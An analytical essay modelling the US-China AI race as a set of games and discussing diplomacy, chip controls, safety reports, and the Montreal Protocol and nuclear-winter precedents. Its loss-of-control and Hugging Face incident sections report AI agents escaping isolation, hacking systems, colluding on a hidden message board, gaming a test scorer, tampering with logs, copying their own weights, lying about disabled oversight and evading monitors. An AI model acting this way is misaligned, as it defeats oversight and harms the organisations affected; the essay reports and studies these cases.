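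Both were responding to an essay by Dario Amodei, who had not offered China a verified mutual pause. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, describes his plan as having three parts: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and eventually global coordination. He did not want companies to stop training models. Alongside this plan, he wanted the United States and its allies to restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, block its remote access to data centres, and prevent theft of their models. He thought these steps could widen the American lead over the next three to five years.

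A Chinese government would have reason to reject that combination in any of the three games. American companies would slow down only as far as their lead allowed, while China would lose access to the chips it needed to catch up. Even a government that badly wanted a joint pause could prefer the existing race to those terms. Guo also said that all parties should work together on AI, which neither commits China to restraint nor rules it out.

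Chinese officials dismissed the slowdown as a stalling tactic by the American AI giants, according to World Journal's *AI的囚徒困境 惟賴默契與互信* ("AI's prisoner's dilemma depends on tacit understanding and mutual trust"). If they meant it, they see little chance that the United States would really stop. Bessent sees little chance that China would stop either. Two governments with these beliefs would race even if both preferred a joint pause.

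The World Journal commentary says that the two powers are in a prisoner's dilemma, but it describes an assurance game. It argues that neither will slow down alone without a firm assurance that the other won't take advantage, and its remedy is a tacit understanding and a minimum of mutual trust. Trust wouldn't solve a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, because each power would still gain by cheating even if it were sure that the other would slow down.

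Amodei's view of a broad agreement is closer to a real prisoner's dilemma. According to Kumari, he thinks an agreement to slow AI development substantially would create an enormous incentive to defect. He would accept a global deal only if both sides could verify it well, or if it were so limited that cheating would give neither side an existential military advantage. He suggests starting with bans on specific dangerous uses, then testing models for acute risks, and perhaps later limiting how fast AI systems may improve themselves.

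### A dialogue that fits every game

Eleven days after Guo's remarks, Trump and Xi ended a three-day summit in Washington with an agreement to hold talks on AI. They had first agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI in Beijing in May. Bessent said then that the two countries would set up a protocol, particularly to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. In September they added a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House said the two sides would meet for the dialogue by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

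InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) ("The US and China agreed on a communication channel for AI incidents") notes that the White House gave no starting date for the channel and did not define which incidents would justify using it or what information each side would share.

The two governments describe the agreement differently. Trump said Xi seemed to like the term "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry neither confirmed nor denied this, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, and said only that it respected the American wording. Guo has called the talks an "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue". A joint announcement can give both sides common knowledge of what they have agreed only to the extent that they announce the same thing.

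Even states that prefer to race have reason to avoid an accidental war, so a hotline doesn't show which game they are playing. Guo called the dialogue an "important pathway" for AI governance, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. The same article reports that Bessent suggested the talks could cover autonomous AI agents that nobody can control, and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors. His mention of uncontrollable agents suggests that the perceived risk is above zero, but it could still be small, which would leave the United States in a prisoner's dilemma or a deadlock.

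The steps the two governments take to make the channel work would be better evidence. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the channel depends on each government first requiring its own large AI developers to disclose serious incidents to it. Washington and Beijing would also have to agree how serious an incident must be before one side tells the other, and would probably need to assign technical staff to the work. A government that wanted only good publicity would have little reason to make disclosure compulsory. Compulsory disclosure would give each government better knowledge of its own developers, which it would also need to enforce a pause.

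Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship can support. He says cooperation is complicated because the United States is ahead but China is near enough to believe it can catch up. In the calculation above, raising China's chance of winning from 40 to 50 percent makes deadlock last until the risk reaches about 6 percent, instead of 3 percent.

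### What followed in November

On November 11, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported a speech in which Bessent said the United States had established the AI dialogue with China as a first step. He expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". Shared testing methods could one day help inspectors, but exchanging them does not limit either side's AI development.

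Five days later the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips and servers. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. The restrictions are stronger evidence of US motives than a speech because they risk retaliation. A state that wants to win might impose them, and so might one that would rather pause but expects China to race, since weakening a rival makes defeat less likely. An offer to lift them in return for verified restraint would have suggested the second motive, but Bessent said he expected the "proper chip restrictions" to be in place.

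Chinese chip purchases are equally ambiguous. Bessent said that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced it could buy under licence, because it was building its own supply. If he is right, China is giving up computing power now for independence later. A government might do that because it wants to win a long race, or because it would prefer a pause but expects the United States to keep using chips against it.

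Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi called for more coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Bessent said both leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA reported that the agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks.

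Bessent said the military agreement had "nothing to do with competition", and the two states may be playing a different game over military AI than over frontier development. Most leaders would want to keep command of their own forces whatever a rival did, which makes this a harmony game. Some temptation to defect remains, though. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's army has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. Xi and Joe Biden agreed in 2024 that humans must control decisions to fire nuclear weapons, but TAG24 notes that little further cooperation followed until 2026.

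In the same television interview, Bessent argued that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This is again a reason to race when the rival is racing. Among the American statements, Trump's dismissal of extinction remains the only direct evidence against an assurance game.

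### Reasons to discount public words

A government that would welcome a treaty may pretend to prefer the race so that its rival will offer concessions in return for its signature. In the earlier example, the government with little fear of defeat would accept a joint pause without concessions if it perceived a risk of 7 percent, but it could hold out for them if it convinced its rival that it saw a risk of only 2 percent. Trump's claim to have no concerns would be useful in such a negotiation even if it were false.

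He also had domestic reasons. AI was an election issue in 2026, and data centres were unpopular in many communities. World Journal reports that stock markets fell sharply on talk of a slowdown, when AI infrastructure spending was forecast to reach up to 2.5 percent of American output the following year. A president who admitted a serious risk of extinction would have had to explain why he let the spending continue.

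Xi was also speaking to other audiences. Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, thinks Chinese leaders aimed their promises of equal treatment at developing countries rather than officials in Washington. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America describes the speeches at the conference as guidance that Chinese companies would interpret and might benefit from following. Speeches meant to win foreign customers or guide Chinese companies are poor evidence of whether Xi would prefer a joint pause to a solo lead.

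Some in Washington are also suspicious of the calls for a slowdown. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, said the leading companies were pretending that the government had to suspend antitrust law so that they could form a cartel. The Chinese and American critics disagree about who would benefit, but both think the proposal would protect whoever is ahead. A proposer could weaken this charge by accepting terms that reduce its own lead. Under Amodei's plan, American companies would use some of their lead for safety while chip restrictions helped to rebuild it, so the plan does little to reassure a Chinese reader.

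Neither government has a single ranking of outcomes. House Speaker Mike Johnson wanted "some guardrails" so that AI "doesn't run away", but also wanted to keep the American edge. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called in November for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Trump told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, yet at the Shenzhen summit that week he rejected "any form of globalist regulation".

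Beijing cannot simply deal with the friendlier departments, because the officials who want a hotline with China are, at least in part, the same people who want to deprive it of chips. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that Chinese officials see divisions within the administration behind the latest chip restrictions, and it quotes an economist who advises them to negotiate "night and day" with the friendly parts of Trump's team. But the Treasury, which leads the dialogue on AI, also directed and wrote the new rule with the National Security Council, according to Mint.

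### Simulations and the views of experts

Simulations let researchers watch people choose without waiting for governments to do so. *Intelligence Rising*, first developed in 2018, is a strategy game in which participants explore how AI might develop. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws on 43 sessions of the game, played over four years and totaling almost 200 hours. Its data are the lessons drawn by the people who ran the sessions.

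The paper therefore records experienced observers' judgements, and it was meant partly to help newcomers to AI risk and policy advisers. It cannot show how the two governments rank the four outcomes, because the game's designers decide how likely a disaster is and what winning brings, and players who lose control of a simulated AI don't suffer a real disaster. The inference problem also arises within the game, since an observer cannot tell whether two racing teams wanted the lead or expected to be cheated unless someone asks them.

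Researchers could easily ask each team, before play, to rank racing alone, pausing together, racing together and pausing alone. They could also ask how likely each team thinks the other is to pause. If teams that ranked the joint pause first still raced, distrust would be the likely cause. If teams ranked racing alone first, that would point to a prisoner's dilemma or a deadlock. Researchers could put the same questions to serving officials, and also ask how they think officials in the other country would answer.

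Specialists on each government disagree mostly about beliefs that such questions would reveal. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China expects Beijing to tighten its rules on releasing models while competing vigorously. Arcesati cannot tell whether possible limits on foreign access to Chinese open-source models come from fear of what the models might do or fear that know-how will leak abroad. Washington would see the same limits in either case, but only the first fear would give China a reason to want a pause.

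## What evidence could change the game a government thinks it is in

A government can move from one game to another if it changes its estimate of the risk of catastrophe (p), of what it would gain by winning (V) or lose by being beaten (L), or of the chance that its rival will pause. Numbers below without a source are invented for illustration. As before, V and L are 1 and the loss from catastrophe (D) is 9, so the threshold between the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game is a 10 percent risk.

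How far an event should move p depends on the government's starting estimate. Suppose an event is twice as likely in a world where stronger AI will escape control as in one where it won't. A government that started at 2 percent should move to about 4 percent and stay in a prisoner's dilemma, while one that started at 6 percent should move to about 11 percent and enter an assurance game. A government that started at one in a thousand would need evidence at least 111 times as likely in the dangerous world to enter an assurance game.

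### What the assessments establish about loss of control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, treats loss of control as requiring both an AI system's capability to undermine human control and its propensity to use that capability against people's intentions. Most of the evidence on capability comes from laboratories. When researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", some disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it. In at least one study, a model copied what it had been told were its own code and weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) to new servers. But models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computing power, and when they misbehaved they usually failed in basic ways or got caught.

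The report concludes that current systems "do not pose immediate loss of control risks", but finds too little evidence to tell whether today's behaviour will grow into such a risk. A government deciding on a pause needs to know whether it will, because p concerns systems more advanced than today's. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly finds that evidence of control-undermining capabilities is growing, but that these capabilities are still insufficient to cause loss of control. It cites the Safety Report for this, so a government should not count the two as independent findings.

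In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, such as strategic deception and autonomous replication. Three of the researchers rated each study on whether it measured what it claimed to measure, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its results would hold outside the experiment. No study did well on the last criterion. Overall, they judged loss of control "weakly plausible", which is a grade for the quality of the evidence, not a probability.

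The evidence is broadest for deception, though it is unclear whether the models were pursuing a goal or matching patterns in artificial prompts. The strongest study of situational awareness, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, is evidence against it. The two studies of replication disagree. All the evidence concerns models available by mid-2025, which were already a generation old when the paper appeared.

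Uuk and colleagues also point out that responsible researchers may never be able to get realistic evidence about the most dangerous properties. Proving that a system would escape human control in the real world would require letting it try. A government that waits for such proof before raising its p is in effect choosing to stay in its present game until there is a disaster.

Expert surveys put numbers on the risk, but the game a government thinks it is in can depend on which number it uses. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, which draws its 15 percent risk from such surveys, notes that median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5 percent, and that an older survey found a 31 percent chance of bad or extremely bad outcomes. At 5 percent the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and at 15 or 31 percent it is an assurance game. These figures also don't distinguish the risk when one state races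 alone from the risk when two do, and whether a state would keep a pause depends on the risk of racing alone.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models with reduced safeguards. The models got around the controls that isolated them from the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to a research model that the company had never released.

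Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI looking into it. They published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). In a summary, Greenblatt (2026) says that about 1,200 agents in separate test environments communicated on an unauthorised message board. Within four hours they developed a universal cheat for the test. They then spent days trying to trick the scorer into accepting it, and also tried to tamper with logs.

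In February, the Safety Report described agents as losing track of longer tasks and being unable to operate autonomously for sustained periods. The attack has made at least part of that description out of date. It also showed how slow a leading company could be to notice trouble. The behaviour behind the attack had emerged more than two months earlier, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*, and OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The company concluded that its efforts to get models to act as intended, known as alignment, had failed as much as its security had.

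The Hugging Face incident can also be read as less alarming. The agents were trying to get a good test score, and a Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". At least one agent refused to join in on the grounds that the scheme was malicious, according to an extract quoted in the comments on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*. OpenAI claims in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the attack as unsafe.

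Uuk and colleagues describe a scale from another paper. At the lowest level, "deviation", the harm is small and easy to stop. In "bounded" loss of control, the harm is severe but people can still interrupt it. In "strict" loss of control, it is severe and very hard to interrupt. The attack on Hugging Face belongs near the bottom of this scale, and the catastrophe in the models of a pause is at the top. The attack does not establish how likely a system is to progress from the bottom to the top.

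The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has listed the questions a full investigation would have to answer, including whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Those questions bear most on p. If an official thinks careless testing would have produced such an attack whether or not stronger AI is controllable, the attack gives them little reason to revise p.

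### Evidence that the prize is smaller

A government can also move from a prisoner's dilemma to an assurance game without becoming more afraid of catastrophe. The risk threshold for preferring a mutual pause depends only on the ratio of the loss from catastrophe (D) to the gain from victory (V), so halving V has the same effect as doubling D. Either change lowers the threshold from 10 to about 5 percent. If the harm from defeat halves along with V, the required confidence (q*) falls by as much as it would if D doubled. At a risk of 12 percent, it falls from 81 to 41 percent in either case.

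Evidence about the prize is also easier to collect than evidence about an AI catastrophe, because nobody has seen one, while companies and countries often catch up with each other.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) make this argument in *Against racing to AGI* with three versions of the same game. They begin with the view of those who favour racing, then lower the value of a mutual race because of its dangers, and finally lower the value of racing alone because they doubt it would bring decisive superiority.

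| Version | Race alone (T) | Both pause (R) | Both race (P) | Pause alone (S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting the dangers | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting the prize | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

They doubt that the leader would gain dominance, because AI may improve in many small steps. A country with a far better system might dominate its rivals, but a lead of a step or two would not be enough. To be safe from challenge, the leader would need a long lead, and rivals have several ways to shorten it. Rivals can steal the model, since AI companies are generally thought to reach only level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale of security against state hackers. They can also "distil" it by training their own model on its answers. If neither works, they can sabotage the leader's data centres.

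The obvious objection is that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up AI research, could turn a small lead into an enormous one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that a state has a decisive advantage only if it controls its AI, and that control is harder to keep when progress is that fast. This reply concerns p rather than V, so someone confident of controlling the explosion would still expect a very large prize.

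They conclude that racing is no longer dominant in the last version, but this is true only of strict dominance. If the rival pauses, racing and pausing both yield 3, and if the rival races, racing yields 1 and pausing 0. Racing is therefore never worse, and pausing is as good only if a state is certain that its rival will pause. This puts the game exactly on the border between a prisoner's dilemma and an assurance game. A further small cut in T, the payoff from racing alone, would make it an assurance game. Their own argument supports such a cut, because they count the dangers of haste against a mutual race but not against racing alone, although a lone racer runs some of them too. If T were 2, pausing would be as good as racing once a state was 50 percent confident that its rival would pause.

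Recent estimates of the gap between the two countries fit their account fairly well. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. Trump's own figure of about a year falls within that range. Seven months is shorter than the one-to-three-year lead that Aschenbrenner thought would be decisive, and a year is at the low end of it. But Epoch's estimate covers published models, and OpenAI had not published the model that led the attack on Hugging Face. A steady seven-month gap also shows only that China follows quickly. It doesn't show that China would catch up if the leader suddenly sped up.

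The prize, V, would rise again if American laboratories learned to keep their models safe from theft, or if the chip restrictions of November 2026 lengthened the American lead. If quick imitation makes defeat harmless while victory stays valuable, L falls more than V, which can produce a deadlock when perceived risk is low.

### Evidence that both governments accept

Suppose Washington privately concludes that the risk is 20 percent while Beijing still puts it at 5 percent. Beijing's best choice is to race whatever Washington does. Washington knows this, so it races too unless it can get Beijing to accept a treaty with penalties. Both governments also race if each privately reaches 20 percent but believes the other is at 5. If each knows that the other has reached 20 percent, and that the other knows the same about it, pausing is the better choice for a government that sees at least a 44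 percent chance that its rival will pause.

A shared conclusion is hard to reach because each side has reason to discount what the other tells it. Suppose Beijing puts the chance that the danger is real at 5 percent. It thinks an American laboratory would warn of disaster with 90 percent probability if the danger were real and 60 percent if it weren't, since a scare might slow Chinese competitors. The laboratory's warning should then raise Beijing's estimate only to about 7 percent. Now suppose a panel on which Chinese and American scientists could each block the conclusions would issue the same warning with 60 percent probability if the danger were real and 10 percent if it weren't. The panel is less likely than the laboratory to issue a warning, but its warning should raise Beijing's estimate from 5 to 24 percent.

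An admission that hurts the speaker can have a similar effect. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which in 2025 called for a prohibition on superintelligence, so his finding that the evidence is weak deserves more trust than the same finding from a company selling AI. If a Chinese laboratory disclosed its own near-disaster, that would do more than any speech in Beijing to alarm the US government and to convince it that the Chinese government was alarmed too.

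The investigation of the Hugging Face attack was not designed to persuade a foreign government. OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), though Redwood Research's web version of the findings (2026) gives the dates as June 26 to July 13. OpenAI could also redact their findings, though the investigators said it had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise. A commenter on LessWrong wanted the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board gets when it investigates American air crashes, but a Chinese reader would still have to rely on an American agency.

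The AI dialogue between the two governments could produce joint findings. Both official announcements describe it as an exchange of views on "risks and benefits", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), and Bessent expects the two sides to exchange testing methods. If both countries also ran the same tests on their own models and published the results together, each would see results that the other had reason to hide. Neither government has promised to do this.

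Tests shared by two governments could mislead both. According to the Safety Report, some models can tell when people are testing them and may behave better as a result. Both governments would then be confident that a model is safer than it is.

Evidence about the rival's conduct is harder to share, partly because each government creates some of it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in 2025 that no race to AGI was yet under way, because governments were investing relatively little in frontier systems, researchers still moved between countries, and many leading models were free to download. They warned that a state that raced because it thought a race was inevitable would give its rival a reason to start. American chip restrictions and talk of supremacy on both sides have since made that warning more relevant, though they have also made it less certain that no race is under way.

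### When good news restores the dilemma

Progress in alignment lowers p, which can undo a pause. Suppose two governments have stopped because each puts the risk at 20 percent, and research during the pause lowers it to 8 percent. Racing alone is now worth 0.2 to each state, compared with 0 for the pause, so both are back in a prisoner's dilemma. If only mutual trust held the agreement together, both will race. Each then expects −0.72, and the chance of catastrophe rises from zero during the pause to 8 percent, so the safety research has left both worse off.

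A pause that only partly succeeds in lowering the risk can turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. If each state loses 0.5 in benefits by pausing, as in the earlier example, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when the risk is between about 5.6 and 15 percent. Below that range, both governments want the pause to end. A treaty made in fear would therefore need its strongest inspections and penalties later, when the governments were less afraid but still in danger. They could also agree at the start on how low the risk had to fall before they resumed, and on who would judge it.

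Solving alignment would not remove every danger either. Misalignment is only one of five independent routes to catastrophe that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list. Others include the misuse of an obedient AI, a preventive war to stop a rival from building one, and a gradual transfer of power to machines that each do what their users ask. If misalignment accounted for half of a 20 percent risk, solving it completely would still leave a government facing a risk of about 10 percent.

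Some who favour racing argue that a pause would delay good news about alignment, because researchers need the most capable models to study. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that racing also reduces research time. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it. Both points can be true, and which matters more depends on how much researchers can still learn from existing models.

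A government may also lower its p because of misleading evidence. According to the Safety Report, early methods for training models not to evade oversight reduce the behaviour without eliminating it, and penalising evasion can teach a model to evade the monitors instead. Test results would then improve even though the danger had only become harder to detect, and those results might lead two governments to resume racing.

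### Whether a warning shot would slow the race

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, David Tan predicts that a limited disaster would not frighten governments into cooperating, although many people expect such a "Chernobyl moment" to do so. The disaster would make states think a catastrophe would be worse, but in his model the size of a catastrophe has no effect on a state whose rival is about to deploy. It could even speed up the race, because a government that trusts its own safety work more than its rival's would be more eager to deploy first. Tan thinks a limited disaster would help only if it led governments to impose liability or share the prize.

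Tan's argument assumes that a warning shot changes D. It seems more likely to change p, the estimated risk of catastrophe, which does not cancel out in his model. With the prize at 3 and the cost of deployment at 1, the advantage of going first is 1.4 at a risk of 20 percent, 0.8 at 40 percent and zero at about 67 percent. An event that pushed a government's estimate above about 67 percent would stop it from deploying even if its rival were about to. Few warning shots would do that, so Tan is mostly right about a race already close to its end.

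Earlier in a race, his case is weaker. If a disaster raised both governments' estimates from 5 to 12 percent, the value of racing alone would fall from 0.5 to −0.2. Each would then keep a pause that it expected the other to keep. Each would still need to be 81 percent confident that the other would keep it, but a public disaster also helps with that, since each government sees it and knows that the other has seen it. If inspectors could catch four cheats in five, the required confidence would drop to 16 percent. A warning shot would therefore help most if a workable inspection scheme were ready beforehand.

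Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the attack was a major warning shot and possibly "the last one we get". It had modest effects on the US and Chinese governments by November. Trump and Xi agreed on an incident channel in September, but they had already agreed to an AI dialogue in May, before the attack. Trump said at the September summit that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Washington tightened its chip restrictions in November.

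According to its technical report, OpenAI planned mostly to repair weaknesses by strengthening its network security, monitoring its models' reasoning more closely, improving their alignment and centralising its handling of incidents. If these measures work, they will make AI safer but also give officials a reason to think the problem is solved. Nobody died in the attack, so it is a poor test of how governments would respond to a disaster like Chernobyl.

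One reading of the attack also supports Tan. An official in Beijing could conclude that American laboratories are careless without revising their view of Chinese ones. That would make an American victory look more dangerous and a Chinese one more urgent. A similar accident in China would make this view harder to hold in Beijing, but Washington might then conclude that only Chinese laboratories are careless.

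### Whether governments are becoming more afraid

Roussel and colleagues think the world is already moving towards conditions that would sustain a moratorium, because the perceived harm from uncontrolled AI is rising. Their evidence is mostly from 2023 and 2024. More than 30,000 people signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause, and hundreds of researchers signed a statement on the risk of extinction. The Biden administration ordered developers to share safety tests, 28 countries signed a declaration on AI risks at Bletchley Park in England, and by May 2024 ten countries and the European Union had agreed to form a network of AI safety institutes.

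American policy then went the other way. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025. The United States and Britain declined to sign the declaration at the Paris AI summit that February, and both countries later dropped "safety" from the names of their institutes. Trump still opposed global AI rules in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xi's calls for coordination on safety fit the claim of rising concern better, although neither leader has proposed a pause.

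Roussel and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 43 percent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned about AI causing extinction, another from that year in which 61 percent of Americans thought AI threatened humanity, and one from 2025 in which 64 percent opposed developing superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe. Each survey asked a different question, so together they don't show whether fear has grown. They also don't distinguish people who think a catastrophe is more likely from people who think it would be worse. In Roussel and colleagues' model, only a change in the second belief would matter, because the model fixes the risk of catastrophe from racing at 15 percent.

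Public concern could still influence a government through elections, as in Baliga and Sjöström's model of leaders who need the median voter's support. But by November 2026 it had not visibly changed the White House's view of the race. The claim is better supported for researchers, whose warnings have become more prominent, than for the US government, whose country has the strongest AI industry.

### Ozone science and the Montreal Protocol

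The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the usual example of science producing a treaty. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would rise into the stratosphere and destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. In 1985, British scientists reported severe seasonal losses of ozone over Antarctica. Two years later, governments agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs.

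The evidence clearly changed payoffs, at least for the United States. In 1988, the Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the Montreal Protocol would cost the country $21 billion and bring benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. If the United States had made the same cuts alone, the benefits would still have been about $1.4 trillion. On those figures, it should have made the cuts whatever other countries did, which makes this a harmony game. It had already banned most CFC spray cans in 1978 without waiting for a treaty.

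Trust mattered more between the United States and Europe. Some Europeans suspected that American companies had substitutes for CFCs ready and were using an environmental scare to win markets, much as Chinese officials suspect American calls for an AI slowdown. An international assessment by about 150 scientists, published in 1986, gave both sides a shared account of ozone chemistry that neither had written alone. That assessment is probably the closest precedent for a joint assessment of AI.

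Historians disagree about how much the Antarctic hole mattered. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, wrote in *Ozone Diplomacy* that it had little influence on the talks, because scientists had not yet proved its cause and the negotiators set it aside. Karen Litfin replied in *Ozone Discourses* that the hole created a sense of crisis that made precaution acceptable, even though negotiators said they had set it aside. If she is right, a warning shot can make precaution acceptable to governments before anyone has explained what caused it.

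Economists also dispute how much the treaty itself did. James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued in 1997 that it largely recorded cuts that countries already had reason to make. Scott Barrett gives more credit to its ban on trading CFCs with countries that stayed out, which made joining more attractive as more countries joined. Either way, a country that defected by continuing to make CFCs stood to gain only some sales of a cheap chemical, with no hope of dominating the others. The case is therefore a poor guide to whether evidence could outweigh a large V.

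### Nuclear winter

Research on nuclear winter concerned a much larger potential gain, victory in a nuclear war. In 1983, Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues calculated that smoke from burning cities could block the sun and freeze much of the northern hemisphere's land for months. Sagan concluded that a country might ruin itself even if its surprise attack destroyed all the enemy's missiles. Like loss of control over AI, this danger would lower T even if the rival never struck back.

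Research on nuclear winter gave the two superpowers a new reason not to strike first, but it changed the game very little because both already expected retaliation and had little to gain from a first strike. The Pentagon told Congress in 1985 that the findings strengthened the case for existing policy, including deterrence and missile defence.

The evidence also weakened. The 1983 calculation used a simple atmospheric model that left out the warming effect of the oceans. In 1986, the climate scientists Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider reported that better models showed much milder cooling, which became known as "nuclear autumn". Officials who had doubted the original result could feel vindicated, even though the milder cooling might still have caused famine. If advocates of an AI pause rest their case on an early estimate that later work reduces, they too risk letting doubters feel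 vindicated while the danger remains serious.

Soviet scientists reached similar results about nuclear winter, but this built less trust than it might have. Their climate models came from the United States, and Leon Gouré argued in a 1985 study for the US Defense Nuclear Agency that the Soviet government was exploiting the idea as propaganda. A larger international study with scientists from both blocs followed in the mid-1980s.

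Historians still dispute whether research on nuclear winter affected the arms race. Mikhail Gorbachev said in 2000 that knowledge of nuclear winter had been "a great stimulus to us" to act, and the climate scientist Alan Robock gives the research some of the credit for the arms cuts that followed. Lawrence Badash, who wrote a history of the episode, found little effect on American policy. Gorbachev also had a failing economy and the Chernobyl accident to consider, and his remark, made years later, doesn't show how much the research mattered by comparison. The 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles relied on evidence about the rival rather than the climate, because each side sent inspectors to the other's bases.
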